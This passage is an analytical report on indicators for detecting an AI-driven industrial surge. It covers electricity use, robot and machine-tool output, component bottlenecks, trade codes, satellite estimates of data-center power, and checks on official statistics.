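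Factories can also use less electricity per unit of output, particularly when AI-directed workers get more out of existing plants. Much of a plant's electricity goes to lighting, ventilation and idling machines, regardless of output. Suppose a plant uses 10 GWh a year for these and another 10 GWh that rises in proportion to output. Doubling output would raise its electricity use by only 50%, but a tenfold increase would raise it to 110 GWh, 5.5 times the original amount. These efficiency gains could therefore hide the start of a surge in electricity data, but a large surge would still be visible.

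If an economy's physical output grew 30% a year while its electricity use grew 2%, output per kilowatt-hour would have to rise 27% every year. Better scheduling might achieve that once, but sustaining it would be much harder because melting, cutting and moving metal all take energy. Electricity data can miss growth if factories burn more gas or coal instead of buying electricity, so analysts should also check fuel use. The data can also overstate growth, because a steel mill that replaces a coal furnace with an electric one uses more electricity even if it makes no more steel.

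Some analysts argue that AI's indirect effect on energy use will exceed its direct one. *The Rise of AI*, by the National Center for Energy Analytics, a US think tank critical of efforts to replace conventional fuels, estimates that AI could add $10 trillion to US output over a decade. Spending that extra income would use energy equivalent to about five billion barrels of oil. The report calls this "far greater" than the energy AI itself needs, but its own figures don't support that claim. Five billion barrels contain about 8,500 TWh of energy, or 850 TWh a year over the decade. The report also expects digital demand to add up to 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by the early 2030s, and gas plants would need fuel containing roughly twice that much energy to supply it. The two effects might be similar in size if AI's demand were at the low end of the report's range.

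A self-feeding surge would need far more electricity than either effect, but might not get it quickly. In Binder's model, generation takes about four years to double for the first time, even with ideal planning. Until new power plants opened, factories could get more electricity only by outbidding other customers. Electricity sales to industry might then rise steeply for a year or two while total demand barely changed.

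## Robots, machine tools and the factories that make them

A rapid rise in the output of robots and machine tools would be the most specific sign of an industrial surge visible to outsiders. These machines expand the capacity to make physical goods, including more robots and machine tools, whereas data centers add computing power but cannot make goods such as bearings or steel beams.

Machine tools cut and grind metal into parts and moulds. Most manufacturers must buy some before starting production (徳田, 2026, *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念*). Japanese makers received orders worth ¥223.2 billion in September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier and the most since the series began in 1988.

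Robot numbers show no such jump. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, compiles the main worldwide count. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, and that the number in operation rose 9% to 5 million.

### How fast robot production is growing

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their estimates describe the period before growth becomes self-reinforcing.

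| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The five doubling times average about three years but vary widely. Humanoid output doubles quickly because it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Robotic arms do far more factory work today than humanoids do, but their output is growing the slowest of the five.

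Even eight years may be too short a doubling time for robot arms. Factories installed 542,076 industrial robots in 2024, 2% below the 2022 peak, according to Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*. Installations grew by less than 9% between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace would take about 25 years to double. Nearly all of the growth in 2025 came from China, where installations rose by about 59,000 to 354,000. Installations in the rest of the world stayed at about 247,000.

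### What a sudden rise in demand could do

Denain and Rivière looked at wars that suddenly raised demand for a complex product. They compared how much yearly output multiplied before and after the shock. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
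| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They treat accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable, a range that excludes rubber and drones. Applied to current trends, it gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. The 16-month upper end looks too low for arms, whose output now grows about 9% a year. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.4 gives an annual growth factor of 1.53, or a doubling time of about 20 months.

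The wartime comparison could err in either direction. Demand for a machine that replaces manual labour might be far larger than demand for tanks, but a robot company can't order a car maker to hand over its plant, as a wartime government can. This uncertainty matters less for measurement, because even a doubling every 20 months means growth of more than 50% a year, far above the 11% of 2025.

### The wait for new factories

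Output can't rise far above its trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière estimate that opening one takes six to nine months in China, based partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Western companies take much longer, but could save time by refitting car plants. Ford converted one in Louisville to make electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Widespread conversions would hardly show up in factory construction spending.

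Building 10 million humanoid robots a year would take a large but not extraordinary amount of floor space. Agility, an American robot maker, has a 70,000-square-foot plant with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that such a plant could achieve 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the figure for car factories. Making 10 million a year would then require about 110 million square feet, equal to some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and between 40,000 and 120,000 staff. But Agility's plant now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on at least a twelvefold increase in output.

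### Why gears limit humanoid output

A motor spins fast but turns weakly. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and a robot's joint that exchanges speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate a ceiling for each component by assuming that robot makers get the entire world supply:

most robots per year = world output of the part / number in each robot

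| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The lowest ceiling, 500,000 humanoids a year, is about 30 times the number built in 2025. The true limit is lower, since robotic arms and other machines also use reducers, and it depends on the robot's design. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think the number of reducers per robot could triple if such hands became standard. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need about 56 strain wave gears, and the ceiling would fall to roughly 210,000 a year.

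Several things could raise it. Reducers must be precise to thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms or far finer precision of chip-making. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they consider a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible if demand jumps. Simpler hands would also help, because a plain gripper can do precise work with good software.

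Making humanoids in very large numbers would take more than additional reducers. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would each support about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Those figures are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about what they make. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

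### Which figures come first

Monthly orders and output figures appear within weeks, while the world count of robots takes most of a year.

| Series | Normal lag | Recent figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, machine-tool orders, first estimate | 9 to 11 days | ¥204.4 billion (October) | 42.5% on the year |
| China, industrial robot output | 15 to 19 days | Growth rate only (October) | 26% on the year |
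| Japan, machine-tool orders, confirmed | 22 to 26 days | ¥223.2 billion (September) | 60% on the year |
| Germany, machinery orders | About 5 weeks | Growth rate only (October) | −1% on the year |
| Japan, core machinery orders | About 7 weeks | ¥1,066 billion (September) | −0.3% on the month |
| IFR, world robot installations | About 9 months | Just over 600,000 (2025) | 11% on the year |

IFR's count is slow because it relies on surveys. IFR (2026) was still asking for replies in mid-March and published the results on 24 September. A surge in robot installations that began in January 2027 might therefore not appear in the world count until September 2028. Some national figures come out sooner. The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) put US growth at 11% in June, and the September release put it at 12%.

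China's monthly output figures fill much of that gap, since the country installs 59% of the world's new industrial robots. Its National Bureau of Statistics reported year-on-year output growth of 26% in October and 32.3% for January to October, according to 王 (2026), *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*. The bureau had reported 29.1% for January to September, according to CRI's *중국, 올해 1~3분기 산업용 로봇 생산량 전년 동기 대비 29.1% 증가* (2026).

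These three growth rates can't all describe the same set of robots. Adding a month of 26% growth to nine months of 29.1% should lower the average, not raise it to 32.3%. Robot output would have had to grow roughly 60% in October to raise the average that much. The bureau has probably revised earlier months or changed which companies it compares. The industrial output data cover only companies with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million, according to Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026), and companies rise above and fall below that threshold. Robot output in China is clearly growing fast compared with total industrial output, which rose only 4.8% in October, but a change of a few percentage points in the robot growth rate from one month to the next means little.

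### What Japan's machine-tool boom shows

The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) collects order data from its members. dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026) reported the first estimate for October on 11 November. Orders fell 8.4% from September's record, and about three-quarters came from abroad, according to Trading Economics' *Japan Machine Tool Orders Surge 65.4% in August* (2026). The first estimates are reliable. JMTBA initially put August's growth at 65.4%, and 宇都宮's *〈工作機械受注〉夏枯れかき消し絶好調継続､8月は前年比164.7％で過去2位の1978億円､外需は過去最高を更新* (2026) reported a confirmed figure of 64.7%.

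September's record for orders is only 22% above the March 2018 peak of ¥182.9 billion (JMTBA, *2026年5月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について*, 2026), before adjusting for inflation or the value of the yen. In September 2025 orders were still about a quarter below that peak, so much of the 60% growth since then only returned them to their 2018 level.

Data centers also account for some of the demand. JMTBA's *2026年4月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について* (2026) describes widespread orders for machines to make parts for backup power, cooling pumps and valves. 徳田 adds sheet-metal cases and connectors to that list, and also reports demand from aerospace, shipbuilding and energy. This series is the closest monthly measure of machines that make machines, but it also includes demand from the compute build-out. Orders from robot makers and machine-tool makers would be a cleaner signal, but JMTBA's "general machinery" category combines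 them with orders from companies that make data-center pumps.

Orders may also be outpacing production. Parts shortages are lengthening delivery times, and 徳田 reports concern in the industry about excessive investment in AI.

Other machinery orders are much weaker. trend's *Deutsche Maschinenbauer verbuchten leichten Auftragsrückgang* (2026) reports that German makers of machinery and industrial plants received 1% fewer orders in October than a year earlier, but 5% more over the first ten months. News On Japan's *Japan's Machinery Orders Fall for First Time in Two Months* reports that Japan's core machinery orders, which cover private buyers but exclude ships and power equipment, fell 0.3% in September. Automated factories would also need presses, conveyors and furnaces, so an industrial surge should eventually raise these broader order figures.

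### Following the parts through customs

Customs data can show where robots and their components are going, with the same lags as other trade figures.

| Goods | HS code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 8479.50, 8428.70 | The second code is for robots that lift and handle goods; some welding robots fall under welding machines |
| Reducers | 8483.40 | Gearboxes for wind turbines and conveyors; ball and roller screws |
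| Bearings | 8482 | Bearings for cars and almost every other machine |
| Electric motors | 8501 | Motors for pumps and appliances; generators |
| Metal permanent magnets | 8505.11 | Magnets for loudspeakers, electric cars and wind turbines |
| Machining centres | 8457.10 | Machines for every metalworking industry |

A part is a useful indicator only if robots use a large share of it. The world makes tens of billions of bearings a year, so even a million extra humanoids would be hard to see in bearing trade data. Reducers are more promising because supply is small relative to what robots would need, which is also why they limit robot production. A million humanoids would need 6 million planetary reducers, twice what the world now makes. Wind turbines could also raise trade under 8483.40, the code that includes reducers, but they would be a less likely explanation if trade in robots rose too.

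Magnet trade data are harder to interpret because the six-digit HS code doesn't separate rare-earth magnets from other metal ones, though China's longer national code does. Electric cars also use many rare-earth magnets, so strong car sales could look like a boom in robots.

### How fast the stock of robots doubles

The number of robots in use grows by what factories install and shrinks by what they scrap. For a stock *S*, yearly installations *P* and a share *r* scrapped each year,

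next year's stock = *S* × (1 − *r*) + *P*

IFR's rounded figures imply that factories scrapped between 4% and 6% of their robots in 2025. Take a stock of 5 million, installations of 600,000 and a scrapping rate of 5%. New robots add 12% to the stock and scrapping removes 5%, so it grows by 7%. If installations keep growing at 7% too, the doubling time is

ln 2 / ln 1.07 = 10.2 years

That is close to what the industry expects. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. The stock last doubled in a little under seven years, and on this forecast the next doubling would take longer.

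Doubling the stock within a single year would take enough new robots to match the whole existing stock and replace those scrapped:

*P* = (1 + *r*) × *S* = 1.05 × 5 million = 5.25 million

That is almost nine times current installations. Makers couldn't reach that number immediately, and the stock would keep growing in the meantime. The next table starts from the same figures and assumes makers install every robot they build.

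| Yearly growth in robot output | Years for the stock to go from 5 to 10 million | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | None; the stock levels off at 12 million |
| 7% | 10 | 10 years |
| 26% | 5 | 3 years |
| 100% | 2.4 | 1 year |
| 160% | 2.0 | 9 months |

If output doubles every year, the stock's doubling time approaches one year but never reaches it. To double the stock within the third year, output would have to grow 2.6-fold in each of the three years, from 0.6 million to about 10.5 million. US fighter production grew slightly faster than that during the Second World War, but from a much smaller base.

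In the first of those three years, output would rise 160% while the stock rose only 26%. Output is therefore the better early indicator, and the stock would confirm the change later. The scrapping rate makes little difference when growth is this fast. If factories scrapped 15% of their robots each year instead of 5%, doubling the stock in a year would take only about a tenth more output.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated a one-year doubling in two ways. The first uses the fact that US manufacturing produced about half as much value in 2022 as its physical capital was worth, so the capital might reproduce itself in two years, and sooner if AI ran the plants around the clock. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly would lengthen that to one or two years. Savings on human engineers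 and managers would then shorten it. Both methods compare dollar values, and neither shows that there would be enough reducers.

### What distorts the counts

Totals for all kinds of robot are almost useless for detecting an AI-driven industrial surge. The five types in Denain and Rivière's study total about 50 million units a year, of which just over 1% are robot arms. Doubling the output of arms would raise the total by about as much as a 2% rise in wheeled robots, most of which are vacuum cleaners.

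IFR avoids this problem by counting industrial robots separately. It follows an international standard that requires a reprogrammable arm or similar device with at least three axes of movement. It counts warehouse vehicles and other working machines as professional service robots, whose sales rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to IFR (2026). It surveys humanoids separately, so if they took over work on assembly lines, the industrial count could miss them and might even fall.

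The car industry is one of the largest buyers of robots and machine tools, so swings in its investment can be mistaken for changes in automation generally. Car companies in Brazil installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, up 212%, probably because Chinese manufacturers were building plants there. Japanese car and parts makers ordered 95% more machine tools in May 2026 than a year before, mostly for hybrid vehicles. In the same month, a few bulk orders helped raise demand from aircraft, ship and rail companies by 150%.

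Subsidies shift orders between months. In February 2026, small Japanese companies seemed to be holding back orders until applications opened for an energy-saving grant, according to JMTBA's *2026年2月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について* (2026). Government support can also drive growth for years. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy. A rise in Chinese robot output may therefore reflect that policy, much as American factory construction reflected chip subsidies.

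Chinese metal and machinery companies installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations grew more slowly in the car (38%) and electronics (16%) industries. Binder's model would predict more robots in machine-making plants early in an industrial surge. But this is only one year of data, and IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by just 5% to 10% a year through 2029.

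### Robots that nobody sells

A company that builds robots for its own factories has no robot sales to report. Unless it answers a survey voluntarily, its machines may be missing from the industry's figures. This gap is small while most factories buy their robots from specialists, but it could grow quickly in a surge. Davidson and Hadshar think the first fully capable robots might mostly make more robots, because that would be the most valuable work for them. Their makers would then have good reason to keep them rather than sell them.

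A company that built a million humanoid robots for its own use would still need to buy motors, magnets and millions of reducers, and outsiders could look for those purchases. If it made those parts too, it would need machine tools, metal and electricity. The more of its own inputs the company makes, the fewer finished goods it trades and the more its purchases look like those of a steelworks or a mine.

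A production loop that closed inside one country could even make trade fall while output rose. For imported parts,

imports = robots built × imported parts per robot

When a country's robot output grows tenfold, its imports of robot parts fall only if the value of imported parts in each robot drops by more than 90%. Suppose a country builds 100,000 robots a year with $10,000 of imported parts in each, or $1 billion in all, and then raises output to a million. If it now makes most parts at home and imports only $2,000 worth per robot, imports still double to $2 billion. If it imports only $500 worth per robot, they fall by half.

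Imports would therefore probably rise first. A country would have to import many of the machine tools for its new parts factories, and a country without its own copper or iron ore would have to import more of both for as long as growth continued. Exports could fall even earlier if robot makers stopped selling abroad to equip their own plants. Falling robot exports usually suggest weak demand, but if use of reducers, metal and power were rising at the same time, they would suggest strong demand.

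China is the most likely place for such a loop, because robot makers, their suppliers and their customers are already in the same industrial clusters. So far the loop does not seem to be closing. Chinese brands' share of the robots installed in China fell from 57% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, as installations by foreign suppliers rose 27%. But some foreign brands build their robots in China, so imports of robots and reducers would be a better test than brand nationality.

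## Satellite images and outside checks on official figures

A company that keeps the robots it builds may be missing from industry surveys, but its factories are visible in satellite images. These images also let outsiders check what developers announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

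### From an image to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the power capacity of AI data centers. They usually start with a news report, company statement or permit that names a town or county, then search images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of cleared land there and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon data center in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

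Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over most sites about every five days, show when crews clear land and put up buildings. Each pixel is ten metres wide, so counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres.

The number of cooling units then gives an estimate of power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

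IT power is the electrical capacity needed for the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates it by dividing the site's total cooling capacity by an overhead factor, which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. It estimates each cooling unit's capacity from the unit's type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's peak power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At a hypothetical site, 100 chillers of 1.8 MW each and an overhead factor of 1.2 imply 150 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site could draw 210 MW.

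If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

Permits and substations provide further checks. Air-quality permits list backup generators, whose total capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though less so at the largest sites. At the first Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a nearby substation of similar size could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the extra power the utility said it would provide.

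### The 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, led Epoch AI's ranking of operating AI data centers in September 2026 with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the history behind that estimate.

| Date | Evidence at the site | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | None yet |
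| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of large cooling fans almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, on-site generation for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

The 946 MW figure appears to come mainly from SpaceX's filing for its share offering, which describes computing clusters of 210 MW and 220 MW and an expansion of more than 400 MW. These add up to 830 MW of server power, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW. The images provide a separate check that the company had built the expansion. The estimate from cooling equipment is 10% lower, and the one from on-site generation is 5% lower.

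By 6 November, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle had become the largest AI data center by power capacity, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its lead over Colossus 2, in second place, is uncertain because Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between about 680 and 1,320 MW. If the two sites' errors are independent and of typical size, the chance that New Carlisle is larger is only about 60%.

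### How the estimates compare with known values

| Site | Estimate | Value for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google building, Omaha | 210.5 MW of cooling | About 212 MW, from water flow in a permit |
| First Colossus, Memphis | 200 to 500 MW | 300 MW, published capacity |
| Stargate Abilene, per building | 147 MW | 139 to 190 MW, range of six sources |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 1.5 GW for one building | Unrealistic for its size |

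The Fairwater error arose because researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat per fan. Epoch AI has known the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was nearly exact in both. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of other reference values. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Product specifications suggest that a unit's cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

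These errors matter less for measuring growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, an error by a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. If the model's estimates are always too high by the same percentage, the growth rate is still correct.

Totals are harder to interpret because the dataset is incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It mostly includes sites that will reach at least 100 MW, and most are in the United States. The total can therefore rise just because researchers have found more sites. Estimates also change after publication. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a reduction in the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from 184 to 170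 MW.

### What clouds and roofs hide

Detailed images are much less frequent than free ones. The dated observations of Colossus 2 are six weeks to three months apart. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists no observations between June 2025 and March 2026, so a building that started up during those nine months could have gone unnoticed until March. Customers can order new images, but clouds may spoil them, and each can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

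Even a clear satellite image doesn't show the chips inside a data center. The Horinger data center has about 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because its Huawei chips do less computing per watt. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment, so the usual method, which relies on seeing that equipment, doesn't work on them. Who uses the chips is often secret too.

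It is also hard to tell how much of a site is running. At Horinger, researchers looked for water vapour, parked cars and coloured streaks on cooling fans, which show that the blades were turning. These signs suggest that a building is operating, but they do not show whether it is drawing 30% or 90% of its capacity. Regional electricity readings can help if the site is large and uses grid power.

Images would reveal even less about a robot factory, which can look like any other large industrial building. At the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume, a million square feet of factory floor could produce about 90,000 humanoids a year, but an analyst would need permits, equipment deliveries or job advertisements to tell such a factory from a warehouse.

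Thermal images could help with both problems, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Furnaces and motors also give off heat, whether or not workers are present. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can show details as small as 3.5 metres. That should be enough to tell a hot building from its neighbours, but converting its temperature into megawatts is harder, since sunlight, wind and roof material also affect the reading. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal tracking of data centers as a subject for future research.

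### Night-time lights and GDP

Economists have used satellite images of lights at night to check countries' growth figures. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, used images from US Air Force weather satellites that covered 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Each yearly average drew on about 39 nights per location after moonlit, cloudy and some other nights were removed.

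One study compared changes in light seen by satellites with changes in GDP within each country, after removing effects common to all countries in a given year. A 10% increase in light went with about a 3% increase in GDP. Light explained about 21% of the remaining variation in GDP, so it is a useful but imprecise guide. Electricity consumption predicted GDP about equally well, but it was available for only 61% of the observations.

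Henderson and colleagues then combined the two measures of growth:

best estimate = *λ* × official growth + (1 − *λ*) × growth predicted from lights

"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" gives official growth figures a weight (*λ*) of 0.48 in 30 countries with very poor statistics, and growth implied by night-time lights gets the rest. Burundi's official growth averaged −0.7% a year and its lights implied 2.9%, so the combined estimate is 1.1%. For Myanmar, the official figure is 10.0% and the combined estimate is 6.5%. The weights depend on the assumption that 90% of the variation in official growth is real in developing countries with better statistics. Official figures in those countries get a weight of 0.85, so lights add little.

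Later research is less encouraging. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) note in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* that light in the United States has been declining while GDP grows. They found that changes in county GDP went with changes in the area lit, while changes in the brightness of areas already lit had almost no effect. More efficient lighting may explain some of the dimming. In *VIIRs Black Marble Data*, a discussion on a NASA forum, support staff list the switch to LED lamps as one possible reason several Western countries dimmed after 2018.

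### Why an automated factory would be hard to see

Most artificial light is there to help people see, but robots with suitable sensors can work in the dark. A conventional factory with 3,000 workers also needs lit car parks and roads, and its workers' homes may add newly lit streets. An automated plant with 50 technicians would need much less of this lighting, even if it produced more.

Any light inside a building mostly stays under its roof. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which an older satellite detected a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, aimed skyward in an unlit wilderness, on only half the nights. Newer satellites are more sensitive, but a few lamps above a factory door would still be easy to miss.

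Building sites often keep bright security lights on all night, so a region building automated factories might brighten during construction and then dim as production began. Dimming is therefore poor evidence against an industrial surge, and heat or electricity use would be a better test.

### Overstated growth in autocracies

Night-time lights are more useful for finding systematic exaggeration. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) tested whether the same increase in light accompanies more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used Freedom House's ratings of political freedom.

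Autocracies overstated their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would appear as 2.7%. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Part of it could still come from some other difference between autocracies and democracies that affects how much light a given amount of growth produces, although Martinez found that economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap.

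An exaggeration of this size could not make an ordinary economy look like an industrial explosion. If an autocracy reported growth of 30%, the average correction would reduce it to about 22%. But the correction may not apply to a particular country or year, and a government that wanted to conceal a surge would have an incentive to understate growth.

Martinez says in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022) that the exaggeration is concentrated in government spending and public investment. Trade figures show little sign of it, probably because mirror statistics, the trading partners' records of the same trade, would expose the difference.

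### The Li Keqiang index

China has the most robot factories and some of the most disputed GDP figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later premier, said GDP figures were "for reference only", according to a leaked US diplomatic cable. Li preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. *The Economist* later turned these into an index, and a common version is

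index growth = 0.40 × growth in electricity use + 0.35 × growth in bank loans + 0.25 × growth in rail freight

John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel tested alternatives to China's official GDP figures in *Is China Fudging Its Figures?* (2015), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They compared them with other countries' recorded exports to China, which Chinese officials cannot alter. From 2000 to 2014, a combination of electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales tracked those exports better than official GDP did, though GDP became much more informative after 2008.

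In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night-time lights to decide how much weight to give each economic indicator in an estimate of China's growth. They found no sharp contraction in late 2015, when many observers feared one, and their growth estimates were higher than the official figures. Doubts about the official figures therefore don't show that true growth is lower.

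The original index becomes inaccurate when the structure of the economy changes. Suppose industry and services each make up half of GDP, and industry grows 2% while services grow 8%, so GDP grows 5%. If electricity and freight grow as fast as industry, and loans grow as fast as GDP, the index grows only about 3%.

In an industrial surge, the index would overstate GDP growth instead of understating it. If industry grew 30% and services 4%, GDP would grow 17% and the index about 25%. The index would, however, give a better idea than GDP of what was happening in factories. Other changes could still make it misleading. New data centers raise electricity use without adding factories, solar power can reduce rail freight because trains carry less coal, and companies may borrow through bonds instead of bank loans.

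### Series that stop

An index that relies on official series can fail if a government stops publishing them or changes how they are measured. China's statistics bureau suspended publication of its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate had reached a record 21.3%. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a new measure that excluded students, so the old and new figures are not comparable. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of series, including some on land sales and foreign investment.

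Agencies sometimes suspend a data series to save money or change their methods, so a suspension doesn't prove that the missing numbers were bad. But it can remove a comparison just when the economy is changing fastest. Outsiders can prepare by saving copies of each release and following measures that China does not control, such as satellite images and its trading partners' export records.

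## Telling an industrial surge from an investment boom

By late 2026, US data-center construction had nearly doubled in a year, South Korean chip exports had more than tripled, and Japanese machine-tool orders were up by more than 40%. An industrial surge could produce increases like these, but so could four ordinary developments.

Energy, construction and trade figures can rise for reasons other than an AI-driven industrial surge. One is a compute build-out without any wider change in industry. Another is a speculative bubble, in which investors pay for capacity that customers turn out not to want at a profitable price. Companies may also be stockpiling, buying early because they fear a tariff or a shortage and buying less afterwards, or a government may be paying for the construction. Several of these can happen together. A bubble looks just like a successful build-out in most physical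 series until spending falls.

### What each explanation predicts

| Series | Industrial surge | Compute build-out alone | Speculative bubble | Stockpiling | Subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid requests | Up, including factories | Up, mostly data centers | Up, then withdrawals | Little change | Up in favoured industries |
| Data-center construction | Up | Up | Up, then down | Little change | Little change |
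| Factory construction | Up, led by machinery and metals | Little change | Little change | Little change | Up in favoured industries, then down |
| Power-equipment orders | Up | Up | Up, then cancellations | Brief jump | Small rise |
| Chip and server trade | Up | Up | Up, then down | Jump, then slump | Little change |
| Commercial electricity sales | Up | Up as sites open | Up by less than chip purchases suggest | Little change | Little change |
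| Industrial electricity sales | Up strongly | Little change | Little change | Little change | Small rise, years later |
| Machine-tool orders | Up, and still rising years later | Some rise | Some rise, then a fall | Brief jump | Up while the money lasts |
| Robot output | Up at an increasing rate | Little change | Little change, unless investors also favour robots | Brief jump | Up while the money lasts |
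| Large sites in satellite images | New factories and data centers | New data centers | New data centers, some idle | Little change | New factories |
| GDP | Faster growth, perhaps late | Small rise where imports supply the hardware | Small rise, then a fall | Little change | Small rise |

Data-center construction, power equipment and chips are poor indicators of a surge, because a build-out or a bubble would also raise them. Factory construction, industrial electricity use, machine tools and robots are more useful indicators. They are less useful early in a surge, because AI-directed workers could raise factory shipments while construction stayed flat.

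Duration also distinguishes the explanations. Tariff stockpiling reversed within a month in 2025, and the US chip-factory boom rose and faded in under four years. A self-feeding surge should outlast tariffs and subsidies, but waiting four years to be sure would lose most of the value of an early warning.

The next table compares how useful the series are. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements.

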